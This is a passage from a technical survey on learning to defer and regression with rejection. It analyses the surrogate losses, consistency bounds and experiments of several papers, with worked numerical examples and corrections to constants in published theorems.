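Cheng and colleagues analysed the surrogate for squared loss and a price $c(x)$. Their first result concerns the predictor. If $\Phi$ is always positive, as the logistic and sigmoid functions are, then for any fixed rule the predictor that minimises the surrogate is the expected value $\mathbb{E}[y\mid x]$, which is also the best predictor for the true objective. The reason is that the expected surrogate at $x$ equals

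$$\Big[\mathrm{Var}(y\mid x)+\big(h(x)-\mathbb{E}[y\mid x]\big)^2\Big]\Phi(-r(x))+c(x)\,\Phi(r(x)),$$

and the bracket is smallest at $h(x)=\mathbb{E}[y\mid x]$ whatever positive number multiplies it. (The same argument works for absolute loss, with the median in place of the mean, and for a cost that depends on $y$, since neither change makes the weight depend on the label.)

If $\Phi$ can reach zero, as the hinge function does, the result holds only for inputs that the best rule accepts. On the others, the predictor's error may have zero weight, and then any prediction minimises the surrogate. This is harmless as long as the system rejects those inputs. It would matter if a hospital later raised the penalty for rejection and wanted the predictor to handle some of them, because training would have left its predictions for them arbitrary.

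The second result gives conditions on $\Phi$ under which the learned rule makes the same decisions as the optimal rule. Once the predictor returns the expected value, the expression above reduces to $\mathrm{Var}(y\mid x)\,\Phi(-r)+c(x)\,\Phi(r)$. This has the form of a classification problem with two classes, "answer" with weight $c(x)$ and "reject" with weight $\mathrm{Var}(y\mid x)$. A loss is classification-calibrated if its minimiser always has the sign of the class with the larger weight. All the usual two-class losses have this property. If $\Phi$ is classification-calibrated and always positive, the learned rule answers when the variance is below $c(x)$ and rejects when it is above.

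The theorem about the predictor does not cover the situation that joint training is meant for. The proof chooses the best value of $h$ at each input separately, so it needs a class that contains the function $\mathbb{E}[y\mid x]$. A predictor from such a class doesn't have to sacrifice accuracy on some inputs to fit others, so the weights $\Phi(-r(x))$ make no difference to what it learns. On the ward, however, the class contains only constants, and the deferral rule determines whether the best constant is 2, 5 or 8.

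For pairs that come close to the minimum without reaching it, Cheng and colleagues prove a regret bound. Let $u$ be the excess surrogate risk. With the hinge or sigmoid loss, the excess deferral loss is at most $u$. With the logistic or square loss it is at most

$$\max\{2u,\;2\sqrt{Bu}\},$$

where $B$ is the largest expected squared error at any input plus the largest price. The theorem as printed has the minimum of the two terms, but the proof arrives at the maximum. The minimum can't be right, since it would make the bound linear near zero, and the logistic loss has only a square-root rate there.

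A further theorem bounds the excess surrogate risk, over the population, of the predictor and deferral rule that together minimise the average surrogate loss on $n$ training cases. The bound typically shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. It applies to the minimising pair, which gradient descent may not find.

### The rule that rejects everything

Cheng and colleagues describe how training can fail completely. At the start, a network that estimates ages from photographs might return values near 0, which for a fifty-year-old gives a squared error of 2,500. If the rejection cost is 60, rejecting every photograph is correct at that point. Suppose the rule learns to do this before the predictor has learned anything about ages. Then $\Phi(-r(x))$ approaches zero on all the training cases, leaving only the surrogate's other term, $c(x)\,\Phi(r(x))$, which doesn't contain $h$. The predictor gets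 no gradient and stays bad, so the rule keeps rejecting and the system incurs the rejection cost on every case.

With the hinge loss, the predictor's weight is zero once $r(x)\le-1$. The logistic loss keeps the weight above zero. For an error of 2,500 and a deferral penalty of 60, the best score under the logistic loss is about −3.7, which gives the predictor's loss a weight of 0.034. That is a twentieth of the weight it would have at an error of 100, so training slows greatly but doesn't stop.

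Their remedy, Slow-Start, trains the predictor alone until it can make reasonable predictions, then trains both functions together. The first phase took 40 of 100 passes through the data for the photographs, 50 of 300 for a set of tissue images, and 200 of 1,000 for the smaller data sets.

Slow-Start begins joint training from the ordinary regressor, the compromise that joint training was supposed to avoid. On the ward, the first phase ends at the constant 5, where every squared error is 9 and the deferral cost is 3. With the hinge loss, the rule can then quickly move to deferring everyone, which makes all the weights zero and leaves the constant at 5. The logistic loss does better because, once the rule has adjusted, the constant 5 is a peak of the surrogate between the two minima, and any small imbalance in the sample moves the predictor toward one of them. Slow-Start therefore stops an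 untrained predictor from making the system reject everything, but it can't prevent this when a trained predictor's errors exceed the deferral cost almost everywhere.

### Comparison with ordinary regression

Cheng and colleagues tested the method on seven data sets. AgeDB contains 16,400 photographs of faces, and the task is to predict the person's age. BreastPathQ contains 2,579 images of breast tissue, each scored from 0 to 1 by a pathologist for how much of it consists of tumour cells. The other five (Abalone, Airfoil, Auto-mpg, Housing and Concrete) are small tables from the public UCI repository. They used ResNet-50, a standard image network, for the two image sets, with the predictor and the deferral rule sharing parameters. For the tables, they trained separate small networks, and in some experiments linear models. They repeated each experiment five or ten times with new random splits.

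The main comparison is with a regressor trained in the ordinary way that answers every case. This baseline is easy to beat when the penalty for rejection is low. On AgeDB the ordinary regressor has a mean squared error of 100.34, so with a rejection penalty of 60, a system that rejects every photograph beats it by a wide margin without learning anything. A stricter baseline is the better of two trivial policies, answering every case or rejecting every case. Its loss is the smaller of the rejection penalty and the ordinary regressor's loss.

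The table gives, for each data set, the tested deferral penalty closest to the ordinary regression loss. The penalty is smaller than that loss in all seven rows, so it is also the trivial policy's loss. The results are for the version that uses mean absolute error as the loss for training the deferral rule; the predictor's own loss is squared error throughout. The last column gives an estimate of the jointly trained predictor's error if it had to answer every case, computed from the reported average errors on accepted and rejected cases.

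| Data set | Price | Ordinary regression | Joint training | Cases rejected | Joint predictor on all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgeDB | 100 | 100.34 | 92.94 | 58% | 134 |
| BreastPathQ (×1000) | 15 | 16.77 | 11.11 | 53% | 25 |
| Abalone | 4 | 4.44 | 2.88 | 34% | 5.4 |
| Airfoil | 12 | 12.96 | 8.11 | 40% | 24 |
| Auto-mpg | 8 | 8.34 | 6.75 | 23% | 10.6 |
| Housing | 12 | 12.57 | 9.52 | 45% | 30 |
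| Concrete | 30 | 34.44 | 24.20 | 44% | 60 |

Joint training has a lower cost than the trivial policy in every row. Its cost is 11.11 on BreastPathQ, compared with 15 for the trivial policy, a reduction of 26 per cent. On Airfoil the reduction is 32 per cent. Cheng and colleagues tried this loss with a range of deferral costs, and its average cost was below that of the trivial policy in all 36 cases.

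Some of these margins are tiny. On AgeDB with a rejection penalty of 60, the system's overall loss is 59.80, compared with 60. It rejects 95 per cent of the photographs, and the standard deviation over the five runs, 0.31, is larger than the improvement. The margin on Concrete at the same penalty is also small, 34.33 against 34.44. Improvements tend to be largest when the penalty is near the ordinary regression loss. This is expected, because the system should reject nearly every case when the penalty is very low and hardly any when it is very high, so a learned rule can help most in between.

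Training with the hinge loss gives worse results on AgeDB than the trivial policy at three of the seven rejection penalties. At a penalty of 120, ordinary regression has a loss of 100.34, but the hinge version rejects 67 per cent of the photographs and has a loss of 111.54. Its loss is 104.29 at a penalty of 110 and 70.24 at a penalty of 70. The hinge loss has a better regret bound than the logistic loss, so the bound was a poor guide to performance here. Such a bound applies only to the extent that training brings the surrogate near its minimum. The heavy rejection looks like a milder form of the failure that Slow-Start is meant to prevent, though Cheng and colleagues did not test this. On BreastPathQ, the hinge version beat the trivial policy at all five penalties.

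No choice of $\Phi$ was best in every experiment. On BreastPathQ with a deferral penalty of 15, the five choices tested gave overall losses between 11.11 and 12.02, and the mean absolute error gave the lowest. On Airfoil, the square loss did better than the mean absolute error and the logistic loss at all six penalties.

The last column of the table is relevant to the argument from capacity. On BreastPathQ, the joint predictor's error is 6.84 on the images it keeps and 40.39 on those it rejects, or about 25 overall, compared with 16.77 for the ordinary regressor. The joint predictor does worse than the ordinary regressor over the full data in all seven rows. We would expect this if training had ignored the rejected cases, but it doesn't show that ignoring them improved predictions on the rest. Showing that would require the ordinary regressor's error on the same accepted cases. The comparison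 with SelectiveNet, a network trained for a fixed rejection rate, comes closer to testing it.

### Rewriting the deferral loss for several experts

With $n$ experts, the rule $r$ chooses among $n+1$ options, where option 0 is the predictor and $r(x)=j$ means that the rule chooses option $j$. Let $C_0=L(h(x),y)$ be the predictor's loss and $C_j=c_j(x,y)$ the cost of expert $j$ for $j\geq 1$. The deferral loss is $\sum_{j=0}^{n} C_j\,\mathbf{1}[r(x)=j]$.

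Choosing an option resembles ordinary classification, which has many good surrogate losses. However, a classification loss $\ell(r,x,j)$ replaces the indicator of an error, $\mathbf{1}[r(x)\neq j]$, while the deferral loss contains the opposite indicator, $\mathbf{1}[r(x)=j]$. With one expert this is not a problem, because not choosing the expert is the same as choosing the predictor. With two or more, one could write $\mathbf{1}[r(x)=j]=1-\mathbf{1}[r(x)\neq j]$, but then every error indicator has a negative weight. Replacing these indicators with an unbounded loss would give an objective with no minimum, because training could keep lowering it by making the scores more extreme.

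Mao and colleagues avoid the negative weights with an identity that follows from counting. Pick an option $j$ and look at the $n$ statements "$r(x)\neq k$" for all the other options $k$. If the rule chooses $j$, all $n$ of them are true. If it chooses something else, exactly one is false and $n-1$ are true. Therefore

$$\mathbf{1}[r(x)=j]=\sum_{k\neq j}\mathbf{1}[r(x)\neq k]-(n-1).$$

Substituting this into the deferral loss and collecting the terms for each $k$ gives

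$$L_{\text{def}}=\sum_{k=0}^{n}(T-C_k)\,\mathbf{1}[r(x)\neq k]\;-\;(n-1)\,T,\qquad T=\sum_{j=0}^{n}C_j.$$

The penalty for not choosing option $k$ is now the total cost of all the other options, which is never negative and is largest for the option with the lowest cost. Suppose the predictor's loss is 9 and two experts cost 6 and 4. Then the costs sum to $T=19$, and the penalties are 10, 13 and 15. If the rule picks the second expert, the formula gives $10+13-19=4$, which is that expert's cost.

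The surrogate replaces each indicator with a classification loss $\ell$ that is at least as large. The last term splits into the experts' costs, which depend on neither $h$ nor $r$ and can be dropped, and the predictor's loss, which has to stay because it depends on $h$:

$$S(h,r,x,y)=\Big[\sum_{j=1}^{n}c_j\Big]\ell(r,x,0)+\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big[L(h(x),y)+\sum_{k\neq j}c_k\Big]\ell(r,x,j)-(n-1)\,L(h(x),y).$$

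In the inner sum $k$ runs over the other experts. For $n=1$ the subtracted term vanishes and the formula becomes the one-expert surrogate.

### The subtracted term

A loss with a minus sign in front of the predictor's error looks dangerous, since training might lower it by making the predictor worse. That can't happen, because the positive terms always contain at least as much of the same error. Collecting everything that multiplies $L(h(x),y)$ gives the total weight

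$$\sum_{j=1}^{n}\ell(r,x,j)-(n-1).$$

The rule chooses only one option, so at least $n-1$ of the $n$ experts are not chosen. For each of those, $\mathbf{1}[r(x)\neq j]=1$, and $\ell$ is at least 1 because it is never less than the indicator. The sum is therefore at least $n-1$, and the total weight is never negative.

With the true indicators in place of $\ell$, the weight is 1 when the predictor answers and 0 when an expert does. Without the subtraction, the weights would be $n$ and $n-1$. With three experts, the predictor's error would then have weight 3 on the cases it answers and 2 on the cases deferred to an expert, which is close to training it equally on all cases.

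With the logistic loss, however, something similar happens even after the subtraction. Here $\ell(r,x,j)=-\log_2 p_j$, where $p_j$ is the softmax probability of option $j$. For fixed costs, $S$ is smallest when the probabilities are proportional to the weights $T-C_k$, which gives

$$p_k=\frac{1}{n}\Big(1-\frac{C_k}{T}\Big).$$

The option with the lowest cost has the highest probability, so the decision is right. But no probability exceeds $1/n$, and the probabilities differ only slightly. For costs of 9, 6 and 4, they are 0.26, 0.34 and 0.39.

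This also makes the weights on the predictor's loss more even. Suppose every expert has an expected cost of 6, and the predictor's expected loss is 1 on one patient, whom it should keep, and 25 on another, whom it should defer. With one expert, the kept patient has nine times the weight of the deferred one, as before. With two experts the weights are 2.79 and 1.51, a ratio of 1.8, and with three they are 4.40 and 3.41, a ratio of 1.3. So although the three-expert surrogate trains both functions jointly, it hardly concentrates the predictor's training on the cases it should keep, and most of the argument from capacity no longer applies. The logistic loss causes this, not the identity, since the true indicators would give weights of 1 and 0. Mao and colleagues used the logistic loss in all their experiments, with up to three experts.

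### The guarantee for several experts

The main theorem of Mao and colleagues turns a guarantee for ordinary classification into one for deferral. It has three conditions. The classification loss $\ell$ must never lie below the error indicator. The class of deferral rules must be regular, meaning that at every input each option is the choice of some rule in the class, as is true of linear models and neural networks. And $\ell$ must already have a consistency bound for classification within that class, of the form $\Gamma(t)=\beta t^{s}$ with $\beta>0$ and $0<s\le 1$. Then for every predictor $h$, every rule $r$ and every distribution,

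$$\Delta_{L_{\text{def}}}(h,r)+\mathcal{M}_{L_{\text{def}}}\;\le\;\overline\Gamma\big(\Delta_{S}(h,r)+\mathcal{M}_{S}\big),\qquad \overline\Gamma(t)=\max\big\{t,\;(nB)^{1-s}\beta t^{s}\big\}.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the excess risk and $\mathcal{M}$ the minimizability gap, as before, and $B$ is the largest possible loss of the predictor plus the largest possible cost of each expert. If training brings the surrogate risk close to the best value in the class, the deferral loss is also close to its best value, apart from the gaps. Like any such bound, this one implies Bayes-consistency.

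The factor $nB$ comes from the identity. For a fixed predictor, the weights $T-C_k$ add up to $nT$, so dividing them by $nT$ turns them into probabilities. Choosing who answers then becomes a classification problem in which option $k$ is the correct class with probability $(T-C_k)/(nT)$, and the classification bound applies. Multiplying by $nT$ to return to the original units leaves a factor of $(nT)^{1-s}$, and $T$ is at most $B$.

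For the logistic loss, $\Gamma(t)=\sqrt{2t}$, so $\beta=\sqrt2$ and $s=1/2$, and the function in the bound is

$$\overline\Gamma(t)=\max\big\{t,\;\sqrt{2nBt}\big\}.$$

The proceedings version gives this result for several experts, and Mao repeats it in the thesis. With one expert, the second term should therefore be $\sqrt{2Bt}$, but the separate corollary for that case has a different constant. In the preprint, Mao and colleagues give the classification function as $t^2/2$, the inverse of $\sqrt{2t}$, and put a factor of ½ where $\sqrt2$ belongs. The proceedings version still has $t^2/2$.

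A small example confirms that the factor must be larger than ½. Suppose the predictor's loss is always 9 and the expert's cost is always 6, so that $B=15$. A rule whose score is barely above zero answers every case and loses 3 more than the best rule. Its surrogate risk is 15 and the minimum is 14.56, so the surrogate excess is 0.44. With a factor of $\sqrt2$, the upper bound on the deferral excess is 3.62, which covers the actual 3. With ½, the bound would be 1.28, which is too small.

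Like other $\mathcal{H}$-consistency bounds, this one doesn't guarantee realizable consistency. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) have since introduced a family of single-stage surrogates for classification with this property, and prove an $\mathcal{H}$-consistency result for one of them.

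## Keeping the predictor fixed and learning only the deferral rule

Joint training requires retraining the predictor, which often isn't possible. In *Two-Stage Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023), Mao, Mohri and colleagues pointed out that retraining a large language model along with a deferral rule could take weeks or months. They proposed a way to learn only the rule for classification, and Mao and colleagues extended the approach to regression in 2024. Alternating methods also require retraining. For example, the method that Okati and colleagues proposed in 2021 retrains the predictor in every round on the cases where it beats the expert.

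A fixed predictor trained on all patients can also be used when no doctor is available. The jointly trained predictors of Cheng and colleagues are less suited to this, because they did worse on the full data than an ordinary regressor. If a new doctor joins the ward, only the deferral rule needs retraining.

### From answers to a list of costs

Once the predictor and experts are fixed, each past record yields one cost per option. Suppose that for one patient the predictor's estimate is off by three days, expert A's is off by two days with a base cost of 2, and expert B's is off by three days with a base cost of 3. Under squared loss, the costs are 9, 6 and 12. The rule can be trained using only the patient's record and these three numbers. Training would work the same way if the numbers measured errors in news summaries or delivery tours. This is a classification problem in which each mistake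 has its own cost, because the rule chooses from a short list of options even when there are infinitely many possible answers.

As with the threshold for a cap, the costs should come from records outside the predictor's training data. Otherwise the learned rule would defer too rarely.

The surrogate keeps the weights of the joint surrogate for several experts, with $C_k$ for the cost of option $k$ and $T$ for the sum of all the costs:

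$$S_h(r,x,y)=\sum_{k=0}^{n}(T-C_k)\,\ell(r,x,k).$$

The surrogate weights each option's classification loss $\ell$ by the summed costs of all the other options. It drops the joint surrogate's subtracted term, which depends only on the predictor and is therefore constant here. With one expert, the formula reduces to the one-expert surrogate of the previous section, except that the predictor's loss is now a fixed number.

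In the example $T=27$, so the weights are 18 for the predictor, 21 for expert A and 15 for expert B. Cross-entropy again makes the probabilities proportional to the weights, which gives 0.33, 0.39 and 0.28. The rule chooses expert A, who has the lowest cost.

The 2023 surrogate for classification uses a simpler weight, 1 minus the option's cost. That works as long as no cost exceeds 1, but a squared error of 9 would give a weight of −8. Weighting each option by the sum of the other options' costs keeps every weight non-negative, however large the errors are.

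### A guarantee in two parts

For a fixed predictor, the guarantee concerns the rule alone. It bounds the rule's excess deferral loss by a function of its excess surrogate loss, under the same conditions on $\ell$ as in the joint case. Mao and colleagues then add the predictor's own shortfall to get a bound for the whole system:

$$\Delta_{L_{\text{def}}}(h,r)+\mathcal{M}_{L_{\text{def}}}\;\le\;\big[\Delta_{L}(h)+\mathcal{M}_{L}\big]+\overline\Gamma\big(\Delta_{S_h}(r)+\mathcal{M}_{S_h}\big).$$

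The bracket contains the first-stage error, which is the predictor's excess regression loss plus a minimizability gap. The second term contains the error in training the deferral rule. For the logistic loss, $\overline\Gamma(t)=\sqrt{2nBt}$, where $B$ is again the sum of the largest possible costs.

The first-stage error enters the bound without a multiplier because a better predictor can lower the expected cost of the best decision by at most the reduction in the predictor's own expected loss. Suppose the predictor's expected loss on a patient is 9 and the best predictor's is 7. If the lowest expected cost among the experts is 8, switching to the best predictor lowers the cost of the best decision from 8 to 7. If the lowest expert cost is 6, switching changes nothing, because the system should defer either way. The bound includes the full difference of 2 for every such patient, even those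 the system defers, so it can be quite loose when the system defers often.

In classification, the first stage also needs a surrogate, usually cross-entropy, so the 2023 bound has a second function to convert cross-entropy into classification errors. Squared error needs no such conversion because gradient methods can minimise it directly. The theorem holds for any predictor, however it was trained, but if the predictor is poor, the bracket is large and improving the deferral rule cannot reduce it.

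The theorem doesn't show that separate training is as good as joint training when the predictor's class is limited. On the ward with two-day and eight-day stays, the constant predictor 5 has zero excess loss within its class, so the first stage can't improve on it. Yet the best deferral rule for that predictor has an average loss of 3, compared with 1.5 for the best combination of predictor and rule. The bound allows this because the minimizability gap in the bracket is 9.

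### One very bad expert

Suppose the hospital adds an expert C, whose prediction for the patient in the example is off by about 32 days and so has a cost of 1,000. The weight of every other option now includes this cost.

| Option | Cost | Weight without C | Probability without C | Weight with C | Probability with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor | 9 | 18 | 0.33 | 1,018 | 0.330 |
| Expert A | 6 | 21 | 0.39 | 1,021 | 0.331 |
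| Expert B | 12 | 15 | 0.28 | 1,015 | 0.329 |
| Expert C | 1,000 | – | – | 27 | 0.009 |

Expert A still has the highest probability, so the rule makes the right decision at the exact minimum. But A's weight now exceeds the predictor's by only 0.3 per cent, down from 17 per cent. Minimizing the surrogate mostly trains the rule to avoid C and barely distinguishes the three options that matter.

Training therefore has to be much more precise. Without C, a rule that wrongly chooses the predictor has a surrogate loss at least 0.167 above the minimum of about 85. With C, a rule can make the same mistake with a surrogate loss only 0.003 above the minimum of about 5,060. The mistake adds 3 to the loss in both cases. The constant $nB$ in the guarantee grows for the same reason. If the costs are always those in the table, the bound for these two surrogate excesses is 4.2 without C and 4.4 with C. Both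 bounds are close to the actual loss of 3, so the larger constant reflects a real need for more precise training and isn't an artefact of the proof.

A model that could set its scores independently for each kind of patient would still decide correctly, because C's cost adds the same amount to the weights of the other three options. But a network of limited size, or one whose training stops early, makes small errors in its scores. At the minimum, the scores of A and the predictor differ by 0.154 without C and by 0.003 with it, so a much smaller error can reverse the choice when C is included.

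When errors are 0 or 1, no single expert can have this large an effect. Suppose the predictor is wrong in 30 per cent of cases and two experts are wrong in 15 and 40 per cent, with no base costs. The better expert's weight exceeds the predictor's by 27 per cent. Adding an expert who is always wrong reduces this lead to 10 per cent, and reducing it to 0.3 per cent would take about fifty such experts. Squared error has no natural upper limit. The theorems assume a bounded loss, but the bound is 3,600 if the longest possible stay is 60 days.

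Extra experts can also do harm in classification. *When More Experts Hurt* (2026) argues that deferral to several experts is inherently more prone to underfitting than deferral to one. Montreuil and colleagues raised the number of simulated experts on CIFAR-10 from 8 to 32 without improving the best one. With the added-class cross-entropy loss, the system's accuracy fell from 81.5 to 71.2 per cent. The cause is different from that in regression, where the harm comes from experts who are badly wrong, because this loss adds a term for every expert who is right.

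Nobody seems to have tested the regression surrogate with a very bad expert. In the 2024 experiments of Mao and colleagues, each added expert lowered the system's error. An expert who is never the best choice can be removed before training, but that isn't possible for a specialist who is excellent on a few patients and hopeless on the rest. Capping the costs at, say, 50 would bring A's lead back to 4 per cent, but errors of eight and thirty days would then count the same in the surrogate.

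### Realizable consistency for a fixed predictor

With two or more experts, minimising the surrogate above isn't guaranteed to find a rule with zero deferral loss, even when the class contains one. If the predictor is right and two experts are wrong, the costs are 0, 1 and 1, and the weights are 2, 1 and 1. Cross-entropy is then lowest at probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. This minimum is above zero, even though using the predictor has zero deferral loss, and in a limited class the rule with the lowest surrogate loss may not be the one with zero deferral loss.

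In 2025, Mao and colleagues corrected this by subtracting $n-1$ from every weight, where $n$ is the number of experts besides the predictor. In the example, the weights become 1, 0 and 0. Multiplying a perfect rule's scores by larger and larger factors now drives the surrogate loss to zero. Since the surrogate is never smaller than the deferral loss here, any rule that brings the surrogate to zero also has zero deferral loss.

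With one expert there is nothing to subtract, and the theorem allows any bounded costs. It therefore covers regression, but it is of little use there because zero deferral loss would require an exactly correct prediction for every patient, and any positive base cost would rule out deferring.

With two or more experts, the proof of realizable consistency assumes that every cost is 0 or 1, which excludes regression, and that at most one option is right. It needs the second assumption because two correct options would make some weights negative. For example, if the costs are 0, 0 and 1, the third option has a weight of −1.

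The paper also proves an $\mathcal{H}$-consistency bound for the corrected surrogate, and this one allows more general costs. It requires that, for every option and every record, the costs of the other options add up to at least $n-1$. In regression, whether this holds depends on the units. The costs 9, 6 and 12 satisfy the condition. If an analyst divides all stays by a standard deviation of five days, the costs become 0.36, 0.24 and 0.48. The best decision stays the same, but no two costs add up to 1, so all three corrected weights are negative.

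If every expert has a base cost of at least 1, the condition always holds, even for a patient on whom everyone is exactly right. Whenever all base costs are positive, one can choose units that make them all at least 1. The bound therefore covers regression with positive base costs, although realizable consistency remains unproved there. In experiments on four image datasets with costs of 0 or 1, the corrected surrogate was 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points more accurate than the 2023 one. These results aren't evidence about regression, where subtracting 1 from weights of 18, 21 and 15 changes almost nothing.

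### Buying advice for the expert

A list of costs can also include different ways of using the same expert, as in the 2026 work of Montreuil and colleagues on expert-conditional advice. The rule has to choose before the advice arrives, so the best policy picks the pair of expert and advice source (or no source) with the lowest expected cost, including fees, given only the record.

Montreuil and colleagues prove that an obvious surrogate, which uses one score to choose the expert and another to choose her advice and multiplies the two smooth losses, can select the wrong expert. Suppose the first expert has a cost of 0.10 without advice and 0.90 with it, while the second has a cost of 0.20 either way. The system should use the first expert without advice. With exponential losses, however, the lowest advice loss for an expert whose two costs are $u$ and $v$ is $2\sqrt{uv}$. This is 0.60 for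 the first expert and 0.40 for the second, so the rule chooses the second. The first expert's high cost with advice counts against her even though the system should not give her that advice.

Treating each expert-source pair as a separate option avoids the error. With three experts, each paired with one of four sources or with no advice, there are 15 options. The paper's version gives each option a weight of $C-c$, where $c$ is the option's cost and $C$ is a fixed upper bound on all costs. This version is Bayes-consistent, but it doesn't prevent the flattening. With costs of 9, 6, 12 and 1,000 and a bound of 1,000, the weights are 991, 994, 988 and 0.

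A large bound does further harm when training records lack some of the advice. Suppose each record includes advice from only one of four sources, chosen at random. To compensate, training multiplies the weight of the observed source by four and sets the weights of the others to zero. The estimated cost then fluctuates with the number of times a source appears, even if the true cost never varies. The paper derives this for errors of 0 or 1, and the same calculation works for squared errors. If a pair always costs 6 and the bound is 100, the estimate from 1,000 similar patients has a standard error of about 5.

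The proposed remedy uses one expert without advice as a reference, because her error is known for every labelled record. A model estimates how often the reference is wrong. For every other pair of expert and advice, it also estimates how often the pair is wrong when the reference is right and when she is wrong. If the reference is wrong in 20 per cent of cases, and a pair is wrong in 10 per cent of the cases she gets right and 60 per cent of those she gets wrong, the pair's overall error rate is $0.8\times0.1+0.2\times0.6=0.2$. The system adds each pair's fees to its expected error and picks the pair with the lowest total. Records with missing advice still help to estimate how often the reference is wrong.

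For regression, the method divides every error by the largest possible error, $B$, and treats the result as a probability. With $B=100$, squared errors of 9 for the reference and 4 for another pair become 0.09 and 0.04. The method counts both as wrong with weight 0.04, only the reference as wrong with weight 0.05, and neither as wrong with weight 0.91. On average, these weights reproduce both scaled errors. The consistency bound is proved for any bounded loss, so it covers regression with bounded errors. But the bound is proportional to $B$, so it weakens if even one pair can make very large errors. The experiments, on checking factual claims and detecting fraud, count errors only as 0 or 1.

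*A Query Is Not a Commitment* gives a method for correcting experts' answers, with both a proof and tests for regression, but in its setting an expert's cost falls as the system learns to correct her. Montreuil and colleagues bound the total effect of unfinished corrections and allow for it when deciding whom to ask. If errors are bounded and the best corrections and their expected errors follow linear models, the total excess cost over $T$ rounds grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}\log(T+1)$, so the average excess per round shrinks toward zero.

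## Estimating the errors and choosing the smaller

The best deferral rule compares two expected costs and picks the smaller. Training on a surrogate loss leads to that rule indirectly, through a score that has the right sign at the minimum. A more direct way is to estimate the two costs with any regression method and compare the estimates, which requires no special loss. If the cost of deferring changes, only the threshold has to change, whereas a rule trained on a surrogate has to be retrained. Unlike the logistic score, estimated costs also rank patients correctly when a doctor can see only a few.

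### No-rejection learning

Li and colleagues call their version no-rejection learning, because the predictor learns from every record, including those the system will later reject. For rejection at a price $c$ it has four steps:

1. Fit the predictor $h$ to all the training records with ordinary squared error.
2. Compute the predictor's squared error on each of a separate set of validation records.
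3. Fit a second model, $\hat R(x)$, that estimates the expected squared error from the patient's record.
4. For a new patient, answer if $\hat R(x)\le c$ and reject otherwise.

With a doctor whose errors count, one would fit another model to her squared errors, add the base cost, and compare the two estimates.

The main theoretical support depends on a condition called weak realizability, which requires the predictor's class to contain $\mathbb{E}[y\mid x]$, the expected stay for each record. The condition is weak because it allows noise, so even the best predictor may have large errors. When it holds, the expected stay is the best prediction whatever the deferral rule does, so ignoring the rule while fitting $h$ doesn't make the result worse. A similar condition requires the class of deferral rules to contain the correct rule for every predictor in $\mathcal{H}$. The ward with two-day and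 eight-day stays violates weak realizability because a constant can't equal both.

Li and colleagues also argue that training both functions together can get stuck even when the predictor can be any function. Suppose a group of patients has an expected stay of six days with a variance of 1, but the predictor returns 10. Its expected squared error is $1+16=17$, so if rejection incurs a loss of 4, the system rejects the group. Improving the predictor alone doesn't change the loss, because the system doesn't use its predictions for these patients. Changing the rejection rule alone raises the loss from 4 to 17. Changing both would lower it to 1, but a method that alternates between them never makes both changes. Ordinary regression avoids this problem because it fits the predictor to all patients, including those the system rejects.

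They also direct this criticism at the surrogate of Cheng and colleagues, but their proof concerns the deferral loss itself. The logistic surrogate has no false minimum there because its weights never reach zero, so an unrestricted predictor that returns 10 for this group can always lower the surrogate loss by moving toward 6.

### Why squared error is enough

Without weak realizability, the argument for squared error gives only a bound. If the stay has variance $v$ at some input and the predictor's squared bias there is $b^2$, the best decision for this predictor has an expected loss equal to the smaller of $v+b^2$ and $c$. The best possible system's expected loss is the smaller of $v$ and $c$. The difference is at most $b^2$ and often less. With $v=3$, $b^2=4$ and $c=5$, the two losses are 5 and 3, so the bias adds only 2. With $v=9$ it adds nothing, because both systems reject.

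A wrong decision adds at most the error in $\hat R(x)$, since the system only errs when the estimate and the true expected error $R(x)$ lie on opposite sides of the price. Averaging over patients gives the theorem of Li and colleagues:

$$\text{excess deferral loss}\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\big[(h(x)-\mathbb{E}[y\mid x])^2\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[|\hat R(x)-R(x)|\big].$$

The excess is measured against the best system of any kind, so with a limited class the first term may stay large no matter how long we train. In the ward example, the first term is 9 when the predictor is the constant 5.

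This bound has no explicit square root, unlike the ones for logistic surrogates, but one enters through $\hat R$, the model of the errors. The second term is an absolute error, while $\hat R$ is fitted by minimising a squared error. If the mean squared error of $\hat R$ as an estimate of $R$ is 0.04, the mean absolute error can be as large as 0.2.

When an expert's cost also has to be estimated, the errors add. If one estimate is off by 1 and the other by 2, the system can pick an option that costs up to 3 more than the best one.

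### Results with a price and with a cap

To estimate the errors, Li and colleagues use a weighted average over the $m$ validation records,

$$\hat R(x)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^m k(x,x_i)\,(h(x_i)-y_i)^2}{\sum_{i=1}^m k(x,x_i)},$$

where the kernel $k(x,x_i)$ is larger for patients more like the new one. Suppose three validation patients have relative weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and squared errors of 1, 4 and 25. The estimate is $0.5+1.2+5=6.7$, so at a price of 4 the system rejects.

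They tested this on eight public data sets at prices of 0.2, 0.5, 1 and 2. In all 32 cases, the kernel rule had a lower loss than rejecting everything. A linear model of the errors, built on features from the same kind of neural network, did worse than rejecting everything in 20 cases and better in eight. On the Housing data at a price of 2, the linear model's loss was 3.74 and the kernel rule's was 1.43.

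The kernel results are almost too good to be true. On the Concrete data, the network's mean squared error was still about 33 after another rule had rejected the least certain 30 per cent of cases. Yet with a rejection penalty of 2, the kernel rule answered 20 per cent of cases with a mean squared error of about 0.75, calculated from the reported loss and rejection rate. Across the four penalties tested, it answered 5, 10, 12 and 20 per cent of cases. If the network's errors were normally distributed with a mean squared error of 40, the shares of cases with an actual squared error below the penalty would be 6, 9, 13 and 18 per cent. The kernel rule therefore performed about as well as a rule given each test case's actual error, which a function of the input normally can't do. The published figures don't explain this, and someone should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on it.

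To cap rejections, the method ranks cases by estimated error and sets the threshold using fresh cases. With a linear error model, raising the cap from 10 to 30 per cent on Parkinsons, a data set of patients' voice measurements, lowered the mean squared error on answered cases from 10.83 to 6.94. Rejections stayed close to the cap on that data set, but with the 30 per cent cap the method rejected 39 per cent of the Wine cases and 40 per cent of the Forest cases. The guarantee rules out such an excess on average if the threshold cases are fresh and come from the same distribution, so the experiment presumably broke one of those conditions.

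### Setting the threshold with unlabelled records

The plug-in method of Denis and colleagues is an older form of the same idea, designed for a cap. It estimates the expected stay and the variance, then substitutes them for the true values in the formula for the optimal rule. The variance estimate comes from a second regression, with the squared residuals $(y-h(x))^2$ as its targets.

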